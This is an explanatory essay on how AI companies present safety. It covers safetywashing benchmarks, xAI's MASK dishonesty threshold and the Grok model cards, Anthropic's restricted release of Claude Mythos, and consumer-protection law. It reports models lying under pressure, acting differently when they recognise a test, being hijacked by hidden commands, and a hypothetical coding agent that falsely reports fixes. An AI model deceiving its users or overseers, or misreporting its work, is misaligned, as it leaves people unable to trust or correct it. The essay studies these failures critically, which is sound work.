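On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, argued for leaving in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. One argument for leaving is that researchers who care about safety give a company credibility with recruits, customers and governments, even if managers ignore their advice. Some of their work also makes the products easier to sell. Outside, they can speak more freely and work for a regulator or an independent evaluator.

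The argument for staying is that somebody has to run the tests. OpenAI was able to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because its staff had looked for deception and reported what they found. If everyone who would object to a release resigns, the decision is left to people who wouldn't. Leike did not tell his colleagues to follow him. In his farewell posts, quoted by Goldman (2024), he told OpenAI's employees that he was counting on them and that they could bring about the "cultural change" the company needed.

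The history of his team supports both arguments. OpenAI had publicly promised the team computing power, but even the chief scientist and the head of alignment could not get it, which suggests that staying has limited value when managers want something else. But according to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its share. After he stopped working there, nobody could replace him.

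Staff have most influence when managers believe they might leave. Most of the Google employees who opposed Project Maven stayed, and the company still gave up the contract. Researchers have little to bargain with if they would never leave, but once they do leave, they can no longer refuse to approve a test result. Fortune (2024) named eight more people, including co-founder John Schulman, who left OpenAI in the roughly three months after Sutskever and Leike did. Those departures were a clear public warning, but they also left fewer people inside who could say whether OpenAI was keeping its promise on computing power.

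## Safety benchmarks and xAI's honesty threshold

Outsiders could not see how much computing power OpenAI gave to safety research, but companies do publish test scores with new models. Many of these scores come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers give to different models. A company can truthfully report that its new model scores higher than its last one on a benchmark for truthfulness or ethics, even if the score rose only because the model is better at answering questions in general.

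### Separating safety from ability

Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and several universities measured how common this problem was in *Safetywashing*. They worked in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They reduced each model's 12 scores to one capability score. They put the tests on a common scale, then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. This single number captured about 71% of the variation among the models.
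3. They ranked the models by capability and again by their results on a safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse order.

They scored every benchmark so that a higher result meant a safer model.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | 82.2% |
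| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get past a model's restrictions | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user seems to want | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

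For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. ETHICS scores were therefore about as closely correlated with general ability as scores on one mathematics exam are with scores on another. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study were closely correlated with general ability.

Five invented models show what this means in practice:

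| Model | Capability score | Quiz on common myths | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 35% | 60% |
| B | −2 | 44% | 75% |
| C | 0 | 61% | 40% |
| D | 2 | 58% | 70% |
| E | 4 | 74% | 52% |

The quiz ranks the models in almost the same order as their ability, with only C and D swapped, so the correlation is 90%, compared with −30% for jailbreaks. If one company made both D and E, it could truthfully announce that its quiz score rose from 58% to 74%. But a straight line fitted to the five results predicts about 64% for a model with D's ability and 73% for one with E's. General ability therefore accounts for about 9 of the 16 points, and most of the rest is because D scored low for its ability. C is more interesting than E, despite its lower score, because it got 61% where the line predicts 54%. Its developer may have done something for truthfulness that the others did not.

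*Safetywashing* gives an example from BBQ, a test of social bias. In half of the test, the text doesn't contain the answer, so a model can reveal a prejudice by guessing. In the other half, which the test's creators included only for comparison, the text does contain the answer. Google DeepMind reported scores on this second half as a safety measure, although they had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

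### What a high correlation leaves open

A benchmark whose scores rise with capability may still measure something that matters. A model that repeats fewer medical myths is safer to ask about medicine, whatever made it improve. A high correlation with capability suggests that the problem will shrink as models get better, so researchers could work on something else. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also have a low correlation.

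The correlation also does not identify a cause. Companies that can afford to build capable models can also afford more safety training, so capability and safety scores might both rise with budget. This explanation is less likely for TruthfulQA, because the correlation was still 69.7% among base models, which have not had the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

How a benchmark is scored can matter more than what it tests. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, which also rewards a model for being right. The Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while a measure that only compares the model's stated confidence with its success rate had a correlation of 20.1%.

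The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and later results only partly follow its pattern. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found in *The MASK Benchmark* that larger models were more accurate but no more honest, which supports measuring the two separately. But xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the rate of sycophancy rose from 7% in Grok 4 to 19% in one version of Grok 4.1, and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a fall to 4% in the next major model. A steady rise in ability can't explain both changes. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), which xAI published under its newer trading name, reports slightly less knowledge on the biosecurity part of WMDP than for the weaker Grok 4.5 (90.0% against 90.9%). A test may stop tracking ability once models are close to the top score, so researchers need to keep measuring these correlations.

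### xAI's rule against lying models

xAI was one of the companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025. In a draft dated 10 February, xAI (2025) set out rules only for "future models not currently in development" and promised an update within three months. It missed that deadline, as Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline* (2025) reported. In July it released Grok 4 without a safety report, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The finished framework and a model card for Grok 4 appeared on 20 August, about three months later than the draft had promised and six months after the Seoul deadline.

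In this framework, xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to have "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. In an invented example, a company instructs a model to sell vitamin C as a cure for colds, and a customer asks whether it works. A tester asks the model the same question in a separate conversation without those instructions. If the model answers yes to the customer but no to the tester, it has lied, whereas if it answers yes to both, it is wrong but honest.

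The benchmark has more than 1,500 examples covering six kinds of pressure, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). Some examples press a model to hide facts from a user, and others to invent statistics or defend a false statement it made earlier. xAI used 1,000 questions.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) defines the rate as the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. An evasive answer is therefore not a lie, and a model without a consistent belief can't lie either. Suppose two models each contradict 60% of their beliefs. One has consistent beliefs on 90% of the questions, so its rate is 54% (0.9 × 0.6) and it breaks xAI's limit. The other has them on only 70%, so it passes with 42%, though it is no more honest.

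The figures below are rates of lying, so lower is better. Gallagher calls the 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking an "honesty rate", which reverses its meaning.

| Model | Model card | Rate of lying | Version of MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | Original |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | Original |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% | Original |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% | Original |
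| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 49% | Original |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | November 2025 | 46% | Original |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 2026 | 27% | "Modified" |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.9% | "Rectified" |

### The coding model and other releases

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated six days after the framework. In it, xAI explained that it had built the model for agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming tasks on its own. The company did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, so it did not consider the MASK result a serious concern.

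The AI Lab Watch post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out that the rule contained no exception for coding models, and xAI acknowledges in the model's card that it can serve as a general-purpose chatbot. According to the framework's last section, the expected benefits of some types of release may outweigh the risks a benchmark identifies. xAI did not cite this clause in the card. If the clause covers a coding model, the limit was closer to a guideline than a rule.

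Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater for models that act on their own. A coding agent that falsely reports that it has fixed a security flaw could do real damage. But xAI ran MASK without the tools the model uses for coding, and the questions aren't about code, so the 71.9% result is weak evidence of how honestly the model describes its work. xAI had a reasonable argument that MASK was the wrong test for this product, but the card doesn't report results from a better test.

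Grok 4 Fast, whose model card followed in September, is a general-purpose model, so the argument about coding could not apply to it. Without reasoning first, it gave dishonest answers to 63% of the questions. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that adding an instruction to be truthful cut this rate to 54%, still above the limit, and cut the rate with reasoning from 47% to 21%. xAI left the instruction out of the released version and recommended that developers add it where truthfulness was especially important, although it had stated in its framework that it directly instructs its models not to deceive users. The card gives no reason for releasing the non-reasoning version above the limit, which makes this a clearer breach than the release of the coding model.

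Grok 4.1 passed, but its two versions lied more often than Grok 4. The card nevertheless says that honesty training made Grok 4.1 lie less often, presumably compared with the same model before that training. With 1,000 questions, chance could easily move a result by three percentage points either way, so Grok 4.1 Thinking's 49% doesn't establish that it would lie less than half the time on similar questions. xAI began giving preliminary versions to a growing share of its users on 1 November, more than two weeks before the date on the card.

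xAI's announcement of Grok 4.1 (2025) prominently featured the model's first place on LMArena, a ranking based on which answers people prefer. xAI listed this result under general capability, which was more accurate than treating it as a measure of alignment. *Safetywashing* had found that researchers often treated the ranking as a measure of alignment, although it had a correlation of 62.1% with capability.

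### A new test and no limit

xAI doesn't explain how it modified MASK, so outsiders can't tell how much of the large fall to 27% with Grok 4.20 came from the model. The card compares the result only with Grok 4's 43% and omits Grok 4.1's higher rates, although it includes Grok 4.1 in another table of safety results. It gives no MASK result for the version in which several copies of the model work together, because the test interferes with the instructions each copy receives.

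xAI suggests that Grok 4.20 may be more honest because it follows instructions better. The same ability had a cost. In an audit using instructions that encouraged misuse, the model cooperated in 32% of cases, compared with 16% for Grok 4 and 20% for Grok 4.1. Attempts to hijack the model with hidden commands succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 2% for Grok 4, though xAI may have changed the test conditions between the two cards. A company that reported only the honesty score would have given a much more favourable picture.

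SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and the card for Grok 4.6 use another version, MASK-Rectified, which doesn't count answers in which the model is obviously playing a role. This is defensible, since an actor who says something false on stage isn't lying. But MASK often pressures models by giving them a role, so the change could also excuse some of the answers the test was designed to detect. Grok 4.6 lied on 1.9% of the questions and Grok 4.5 on 0.67%. These figures can be compared with each other but not with the 49% from November 2025.

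In December 2025 xAI (2025) kept the original limit in the framework it wrote to comply with California's SB 53, so the promise gained some legal force. In the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) dropped the limit and no longer mentions MASK. The company now judges from the evidence as a whole whether a model's risks are "acceptable". Its latest published rate was well under the limit at the time, so it probably did not make the change to allow a particular release. But the change removed the number that critics had used to show a breach. The Grok 4.6 card reports that the model is below the framework's "safety thresholds" for biological knowledge, although the framework gives no figures for them.

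### What the threshold did not cover

In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X used Grok to edit photographs of real people, mostly women and some children, to sexualize them or show them nearly naked. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The UK regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened formal investigations into X, and California's attorney general investigated xAI. The company restricted such edits in January. Dataconomy had already reported in May 2025 that Grok would undress women in photos on request.

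Neither of the framework's two numerical limits covered images of real people. xAI had introduced the MASK limit to address loss of control, so the incident doesn't show that the limit failed for that purpose. But xAI had also presented Grok's use on X as a safeguard, because staff could watch public conversations and respond quickly. In this case, the abuse spread widely in public before the company stopped it.

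### What a threshold needs

A limit on a benchmark score needs a reason that connects the score to a harm, and xAI never explained why it set its limit at one half. The AI Lab Watch post argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. That slightly overstates the case, since it is useful to know whether a model habitually deceives users. But a model that lies on its operator's instructions is obeying its operator, and developers most fear a model that would deceive its operator too.

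A developer could instead set its threshold by working backwards from the number of missed false reports it can tolerate. Suppose a coding agent submits 1,000 changes a day and staff check 5% of them. If the agent lies about 1% of its changes, it makes about 10 false reports a day, and staff miss nine or ten of them. A developer that could tolerate only one missed report a day would need a lying rate of about 0.1%.

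The company also has to fix the test conditions in advance. xAI's filter for Grok 4.1 missed 3% of restricted biology questions, but 20% when users added text designed to get past it. The framework set a limit of 5% for such questions without specifying whether it applied when users tried to evade the filter. The limit should also allow for chance. To be reasonably confident that a model's true dishonesty rate was below 50%, xAI would have needed a result of about 47% or less on 1,000 questions, which Grok 4 achieved but Grok 4.1 Thinking did not.

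When a company improves its test, it can run the old model on the new test, or the new model on the old test, so that outsiders can tell whether a better score comes from a better model or an easier test. SpaceXAI did this for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 but not for the earlier models.

Outside testers with unpublished questions would help, because a company that trains its models to be honest may partly be training them to do well on a public test. xAI acknowledges in its 2025 framework that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and Grok 4.20's output mentioned that it might be in a test in 9% of audit cases. Companies also make mistakes that nobody outside can catch. In November 2025, xAI discovered that a refusal test it had described as covering several languages had used only the English questions. xAI let outside evaluators audit an early version of Grok 4.20 for deception, but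 the model card doesn't include the findings.

Finally, failing a benchmark has to change what the company releases. xAI had a fairly easy way to obey its own rule in September 2025, because Grok 4 Fast met the limit when it reasoned before answering. The company could have sold only that version until the faster one improved, though it would have lost some customers who wanted the quickest replies.

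## Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos

xAI's critics thought it made its models look safer than they were. In April 2026 Anthropic faced the opposite accusation. It announced that it would not sell its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because the model was too good at breaking into software, and critics replied that the warning was an advertisement. A company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful, and AI companies sell powerful models.

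Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) suggests that AI companies volunteer alarming stories about their models because such stories are "the best advertising money can't buy". It gives the example of the system card OpenAI chose to publish for GPT-4, which told an alarming story about the model's behavior without mentioning the human prompts and interventions behind it. David Sacks, an ally of President Trump, had earlier accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, many of the industry's critics would agree with him that such talk makes the companies seem more valuable.

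In February 2019, OpenAI similarly withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote text, when it announced the model, because people might use it to produce fake news. Some researchers approved and others called it a publicity stunt. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts that OpenAI released progressively larger versions from May and the full model in November, after the harms it feared had not appeared. By then people could use other models instead, so withholding GPT-2 protected nobody, and the fear seems to have been premature. Jack Clark, who handled the announcement as OpenAI's policy director, later co-founded Anthropic.

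### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, claimed that AI could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic expected other AI developers, some of them less careful, to reach the same level soon, and it wanted the owners of important software to fix its flaws first.

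Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to the model to 11 outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The credits cost Anthropic only what it spends on running the model, which is less than their face value. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it generated.

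Anthropic published a 244-page system card, its first for a model that was not commercially available, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The company gave technical details only of flaws that developers had already fixed. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a written description of the flaw. The hash does not reveal the description, but will let Anthropic prove later that it had written it by April.

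Keeping unfixed flaws secret is sensible because describing them would help attackers, but it meant outsiders had to take the claim of "thousands" largely on trust. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* pointed out that people had reviewed only 198 of the findings by hand. A random sample of that size is enough to estimate the share of findings that are real flaws to within about seven percentage points, so how Anthropic chose the 198 matters more than the small number reviewed.

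### Khlaaf's objections

Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, and a former safety engineer at OpenAI. On 12 April she told The Observer that Anthropic had provided no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rates, which measure how often the model reports a flaw that isn't there. The institute reproduces her remarks in *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*. Mashable's *Is Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing a PR stunt?* (2026) reports that she also wanted to know how much human review the findings had needed.

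A count of findings means little without the omitted information. A tool that reports 1,000 flaws, 50 of them real, creates weeks of sorting. A tool that reports 60 flaws, 50 of them real, sounds less impressive but is far more useful.

Khlaaf also objected to the restriction itself. In her view, Anthropic presented secrecy as a favour to the public when it actually stopped outside experts from checking the company's claims. She questioned whether Anthropic was trying to attract investment, and told The Guardian that the announcement was meant "to show that they're open for business". Anthropic did not answer Mashable's repeated questions about her concerns.

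Khlaaf's request for data was reasonable. Anthropic had compared Mythos with its own earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which doesn't show whether a security team should replace its existing tools. But the restriction did not prevent all independent testing. Within days of her remarks, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own results.

### Tests of attacking

AISI gave Mythos access to simulated networks and told it to attack them. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The table shows AISI's results beside Anthropic's own figures, as reported by The Decoder.

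| Test | Tester | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws in open-source software | Anthropic | 66.6% | 83.1% |
| Working attacks on known flaws in the Firefox browser, in several hundred attempts | Anthropic | 2 | 181 |
| Average steps completed in the 32-step simulation | AISI | 16 | 22 |
| Simulations completed in full | AISI | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended systems on its own once it had network access. The simulations had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company. Mythos failed to finish a second simulation, of an industrial system.

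In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos. It finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Chance could explain much of the rise from three to six on the first simulation, but no model had previously finished the second.

Mythos was less exceptional than the April announcement implied. In February, AISI had estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" that rate. OpenAI was therefore close behind within weeks, which fits Anthropic's forecast that such abilities would soon spread.

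### Tests of finding flaws

AISI's simulations did not test whether Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws. Anthropic had promised to report on that within 90 days and did so in 45, on 22 May. *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) announced that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity.

Anthropic said Mythos reported 23,019 issues in the company's own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Anthropic and six outside security firms checked 1,752 of those 6,202, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that 90.6% of the checked issues were real, which is about 1,590 flaws. If the same rate held for the rest of the 6,202, the total would be around 5,600.

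This answered Khlaaf's question about false positives for the findings that people had checked. But Mythos itself had rated the findings' severity. VulnCheck, a security firm that examined a list of findings Anthropic published, notes that a project's maintainers may know that an attacker can't reach the faulty code, or that somebody has already reported the flaw.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se (2026), that Mythos had described about twenty ordinary bugs in curl "very nicely", with barely any false positives. Mythos also flagged five flaws as vulnerabilities, but only one was real, and it was of low severity, according to AI Productivity. Stenberg added that every earlier AI tool had led to more fixes than Mythos. But those tools had presumably left fewer flaws for Mythos to find.

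Semgrep, which has its own code-scanning software to sell, made the kind of comparison Khlaaf had asked for, on one class of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* reports that 80% of the flaws Mythos flagged were real but that it found only 13.9% of the flaws present. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, beat it on both measures for $4.29 a run. Semgrep acknowledges that it graded Mythos by a different method and that the version it tested was also looking for many other kinds of flaw.

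Other critics had claimed more broadly that cheap models could match Mythos, citing a study by the security company AISLE. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* argues that the study did not show that a cheap model could find the same flaws when simply told to search a large program. AISLE's researchers also acknowledged that turning a flaw into a working attack might require a model as capable as Mythos.

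The evidence that Mythos improved on earlier models is much stronger for exploiting software flaws than for finding them. Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, notes that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding over 500 unknown flaws, some of them decades old. But Mythos could often turn a flaw into a working attack, which Opus 4.6 could rarely do.

By the May update, developers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move", found something "fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Techzine reports that a serious flaw took about two weeks to fix on average and that some volunteer open-source maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, which is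 an ordinary explanation for the low number of fixes. Schneier's complaint about secrecy is harder to answer, since Anthropic could have published more about its methods without describing any unfixed flaw.

### Fable 5 and the export-control order

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes it as Mythos with added safeguards, which pass risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the AI critic Gary Marcus mocked the company for deciding after two months that the model was no longer too dangerous. This was a little unfair, because Anthropic had written in April that it eventually wanted to offer models of this class widely, once it had better safeguards. Outsiders could still reasonably ask whether two months was enough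 time for the people fixing software.

Some of the safeguards also protected Anthropic's business. Fable 5 passed to another model any requests that looked like distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a stronger one's answers. People building their own AI also got a weaker model, at first without being told. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, replied that if Anthropic wanted to slow AI's self-improvement, it should stop using the model for its own frontier research and let everyone else have it. After a day of complaints, Anthropic agreed to tell users when they were getting the weaker model (Fortune, 2026), but it kept the limit.

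On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Lawyers questioned whether export law, which governs transfers of sensitive technology, could cover merely using a model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026).

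The department later let some trusted partners regain access. On 30 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 the next day. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls this a fragile truce.

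The order is weak evidence that the models were dangerous. The government cited national security but did not publish its directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted while the order was in force. The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's designation, and the Stimson Center describes concern that officials could use such controls to discipline companies that defy them. The episode does show that a warning can harm the company that gives it. Anthropic had told officials for two months that models like this could threaten national security, which made it harder for the company to object when the government issued an order on those grounds.

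### How a true warning can also sell

Anthropic's main warning largely proved correct. Mythos could carry out long attacks on weakly defended networks, and other AI systems soon showed related abilities. LSU's *Shaking Pandora's Box* says Google's security researchers reported that attackers had used an AI system to find a new flaw, write a working attack and prepare to use it on a large scale. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's claim that Mythos found thousands of real flaws also looks right, though their severity is less certain. The evidence doesn't support the popular impression that Mythos was far better than every other tool at finding flaws. It also doesn't support newspaper columnists' fear that a teenager could use Mythos to shut down a power grid, which security experts told Mashable was very unlikely.

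The warning still helped Anthropic, in ways that did not depend on it being false. Finding flaws in every major operating system takes great programming skill, which many of Anthropic's customers pay for. The restricted release also gave some of the world's largest companies access to the model before anyone else could buy it, and supported Anthropic's reputation for caution, which appeals to business customers. Marcus notes that the company's valuation rose sharply after the announcement.

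This is why the benefit to Anthropic is little evidence of whether it was honest. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous. Suppose the company would always warn the public about a dangerous model, but would also warn about a harmless one 60% of the time for the publicity. Hearing the warning should raise the outsider's estimate only to about 42%. If the model then passes an independent test that dangerous models pass 80% of the time and harmless ones 10%, the estimate rises to 85%.

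Anthropic kept Mythos from most customers for two months, which was better evidence that it took the risk seriously than the warning alone, because it gave up revenue by doing so. But Anthropic has not shown how much revenue it gave up, or whether it had enough computing power to serve everyone in April. It could also have given the same partners access more quietly. Div Garg, an AI researcher at Stanford, told Mashable that one could argue no public announcement was needed, though he thought limiting access was right. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, judged the restriction necessary in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026), but conceded that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz.

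Dario Amodei denies that talk of danger is why people distrust AI. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced in August, he blamed a much older distrust of companies and governments, and argued that a "glitzy marketing campaign" would not fix it. Project Glasswing, named after a butterfly, had its own website and a video in which an Anthropic researcher said he had found more bugs in a few weeks than in the rest of his life.

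## Safety claims under consumer protection law

Anthropic's warning about Mythos helped its business, but US law does not forbid a true statement just because it promotes a product. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can, however, act against companies that deceive consumers with false assurances, and every state has a consumer protection law that its attorney general can enforce. Unlike outside critics and researchers, these officials can use the law to demand a company's internal documents and ask a court for penalties.

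### The three elements of deception

The FTC (1983) set out its test for a deceptive practice in a letter to Congress, and the FTC still gives advertisers a short version of it. The test has three elements:

1. A claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead people. The FTC does not have to show that anyone believed it.
2. It would mislead consumers who act reasonably. The letter's example of an unreasonable reader is someone who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. If a company aims its advertising at children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand it.
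3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC presumes this for express claims and also treats claims that significantly involve safety as material.

The rule does not require an intention to deceive, so a company can break it with a claim it believes is true. Biddle and colleagues' definition of ethics-washing similarly depends on what a company says and does, not on its motives.

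If a company tells parents that its homework chatbot blocks 99% of conversations about self-harm, but its own tests show 80%, the claim is false, a reasonable parent would believe it, and many would choose the product because of it. If the company says only that its protections are "industry-leading", an official would have to establish which products the company meant, what counts as a protection and who measured it, and the company could probably find some test on which it ranked first.

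The FTC also generally does not pursue puffery, meaning obvious exaggeration that ordinary people do not take seriously, or honest opinions whose limits people understand. But it once rejected the argument that "electronic miracle" was mere puffery for a television antenna, because the phrase made the seller's other exaggerated claims more believable. Similarly, "industry-leading" beside a table of test results could become a factual claim that the product scored best on those tests.

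The FTC is slower to sue over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge for themselves, since a seller who lied would lose repeat customers. Many people use a chatbot every day, but they can't tell from their own conversations how often it gives other people dangerous answers, so their experience is a poor substitute for enforcement when a company makes safety claims.

### IntelliVision and Pieces Technologies

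In December 2024 the FTC announced a settlement with IntelliVision, which makes face-recognition software used in home security systems. The company had advertised the software as free of gender and racial bias. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision lacked evidence for this claim, and that the software's error rates in US government tests varied by sex and region of birth. IntelliVision had also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, but according to the FTC, it had used pictures of about 100,000 people and generated variations of them.

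Researchers define bias in several ways, and IntelliVision had not told buyers which definition it meant by "free of bias". Andrew Ferguson, then one of the FTC's five commissioners, argued in a separate statement that the company therefore needed evidence for every reasonable definition. His reasoning fits the 1983 letter, under which a seller is liable if a claim has more than one reasonable meaning and one of them is false. The claim was also absolute, so any measured difference between groups counts against it. "Industry-leading" is harder to disprove, because a company can have many faults and still lead its industry.

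IntelliVision paid no fine. It agreed not to make claims about the software's accuracy or bias without reliable tests to support them, and each violation could cost it more than $50,000.

The other case involved Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, meaning that the software almost never made up something serious. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, concluded that figures like this were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety. In a September 2024 settlement, Pieces denied breaking the law and paid no penalty. For five years, it must explain how it defines and calculates any such figure it advertises, or have an independent auditor check the product's performance.

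Even if reviewers found no severe errors, they would need to examine about 300,000 summaries to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. An investigator can ask for the records of that review. The settlement gives no estimate of the true rate, so it shows that Texas doubted the claimed rate but doesn't show that the software was dangerous.

The Securities and Exchange Commission's AI-washing cases concerned false claims about using AI, not about AI safety. In March 2024, for example, the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions paid a combined $400,000 in penalties over such claims.

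### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The state's definition of a deceptive act is almost the same as the FTC's. But according to PPC Land (2026), the suit has ten counts, including negligence and defective design, and the state could win on some of them even if every OpenAI advertisement was accurate.

In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state claims personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements. It makes all its other allegations "upon information and belief", meaning it thinks they are true but does not claim to know first-hand. The table lists the main statements that Florida alleges are false, the evidence it offers, and a difficulty with each.

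| Alleged false claim | Evidence Florida offers | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT is safe to use | Deaths after conversations with ChatGPT; harmful advice to researchers who posed as teenagers | "Safe" has no fixed meaning, and few people expect a product never to cause harm |
| ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing | About one week of tests for the model GPT-4o, where Florida says months were necessary | The evidence concerns a model from May 2024 |
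| ChatGPT can carry out complex tasks | Invented court cases, wrong tax advice, and a study in which AI chatbots made errors in about 45% of answers about the news | Many users already know that chatbots make mistakes |
| ChatGPT has human characteristics | Its use of "I" and of emotional language | Most users know they are talking to a program |

Florida also accuses OpenAI of failing to warn people about the dangers. This allegation may be easier to prove than some of the others, because the law covers omissions and the state does not have to settle what "safe" means. Florida would still have to show that OpenAI left out something that mattered to users' decisions.

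The most concrete statement in the case is a LinkedIn advertisement that assured parents ChatGPT came with "always-on teen safety protections" and extra parental controls. Florida replies that the free version does not check users' ages, and that parents receive alerts only if the family links its accounts, and then only in "limited situations". OpenAI could answer that the statement is literally true because the controls exist. A court that followed the FTC's approach would consider the advertisement's overall impression, in particular whether a reasonable parent would think "always-on" covered a child who had not linked an account.

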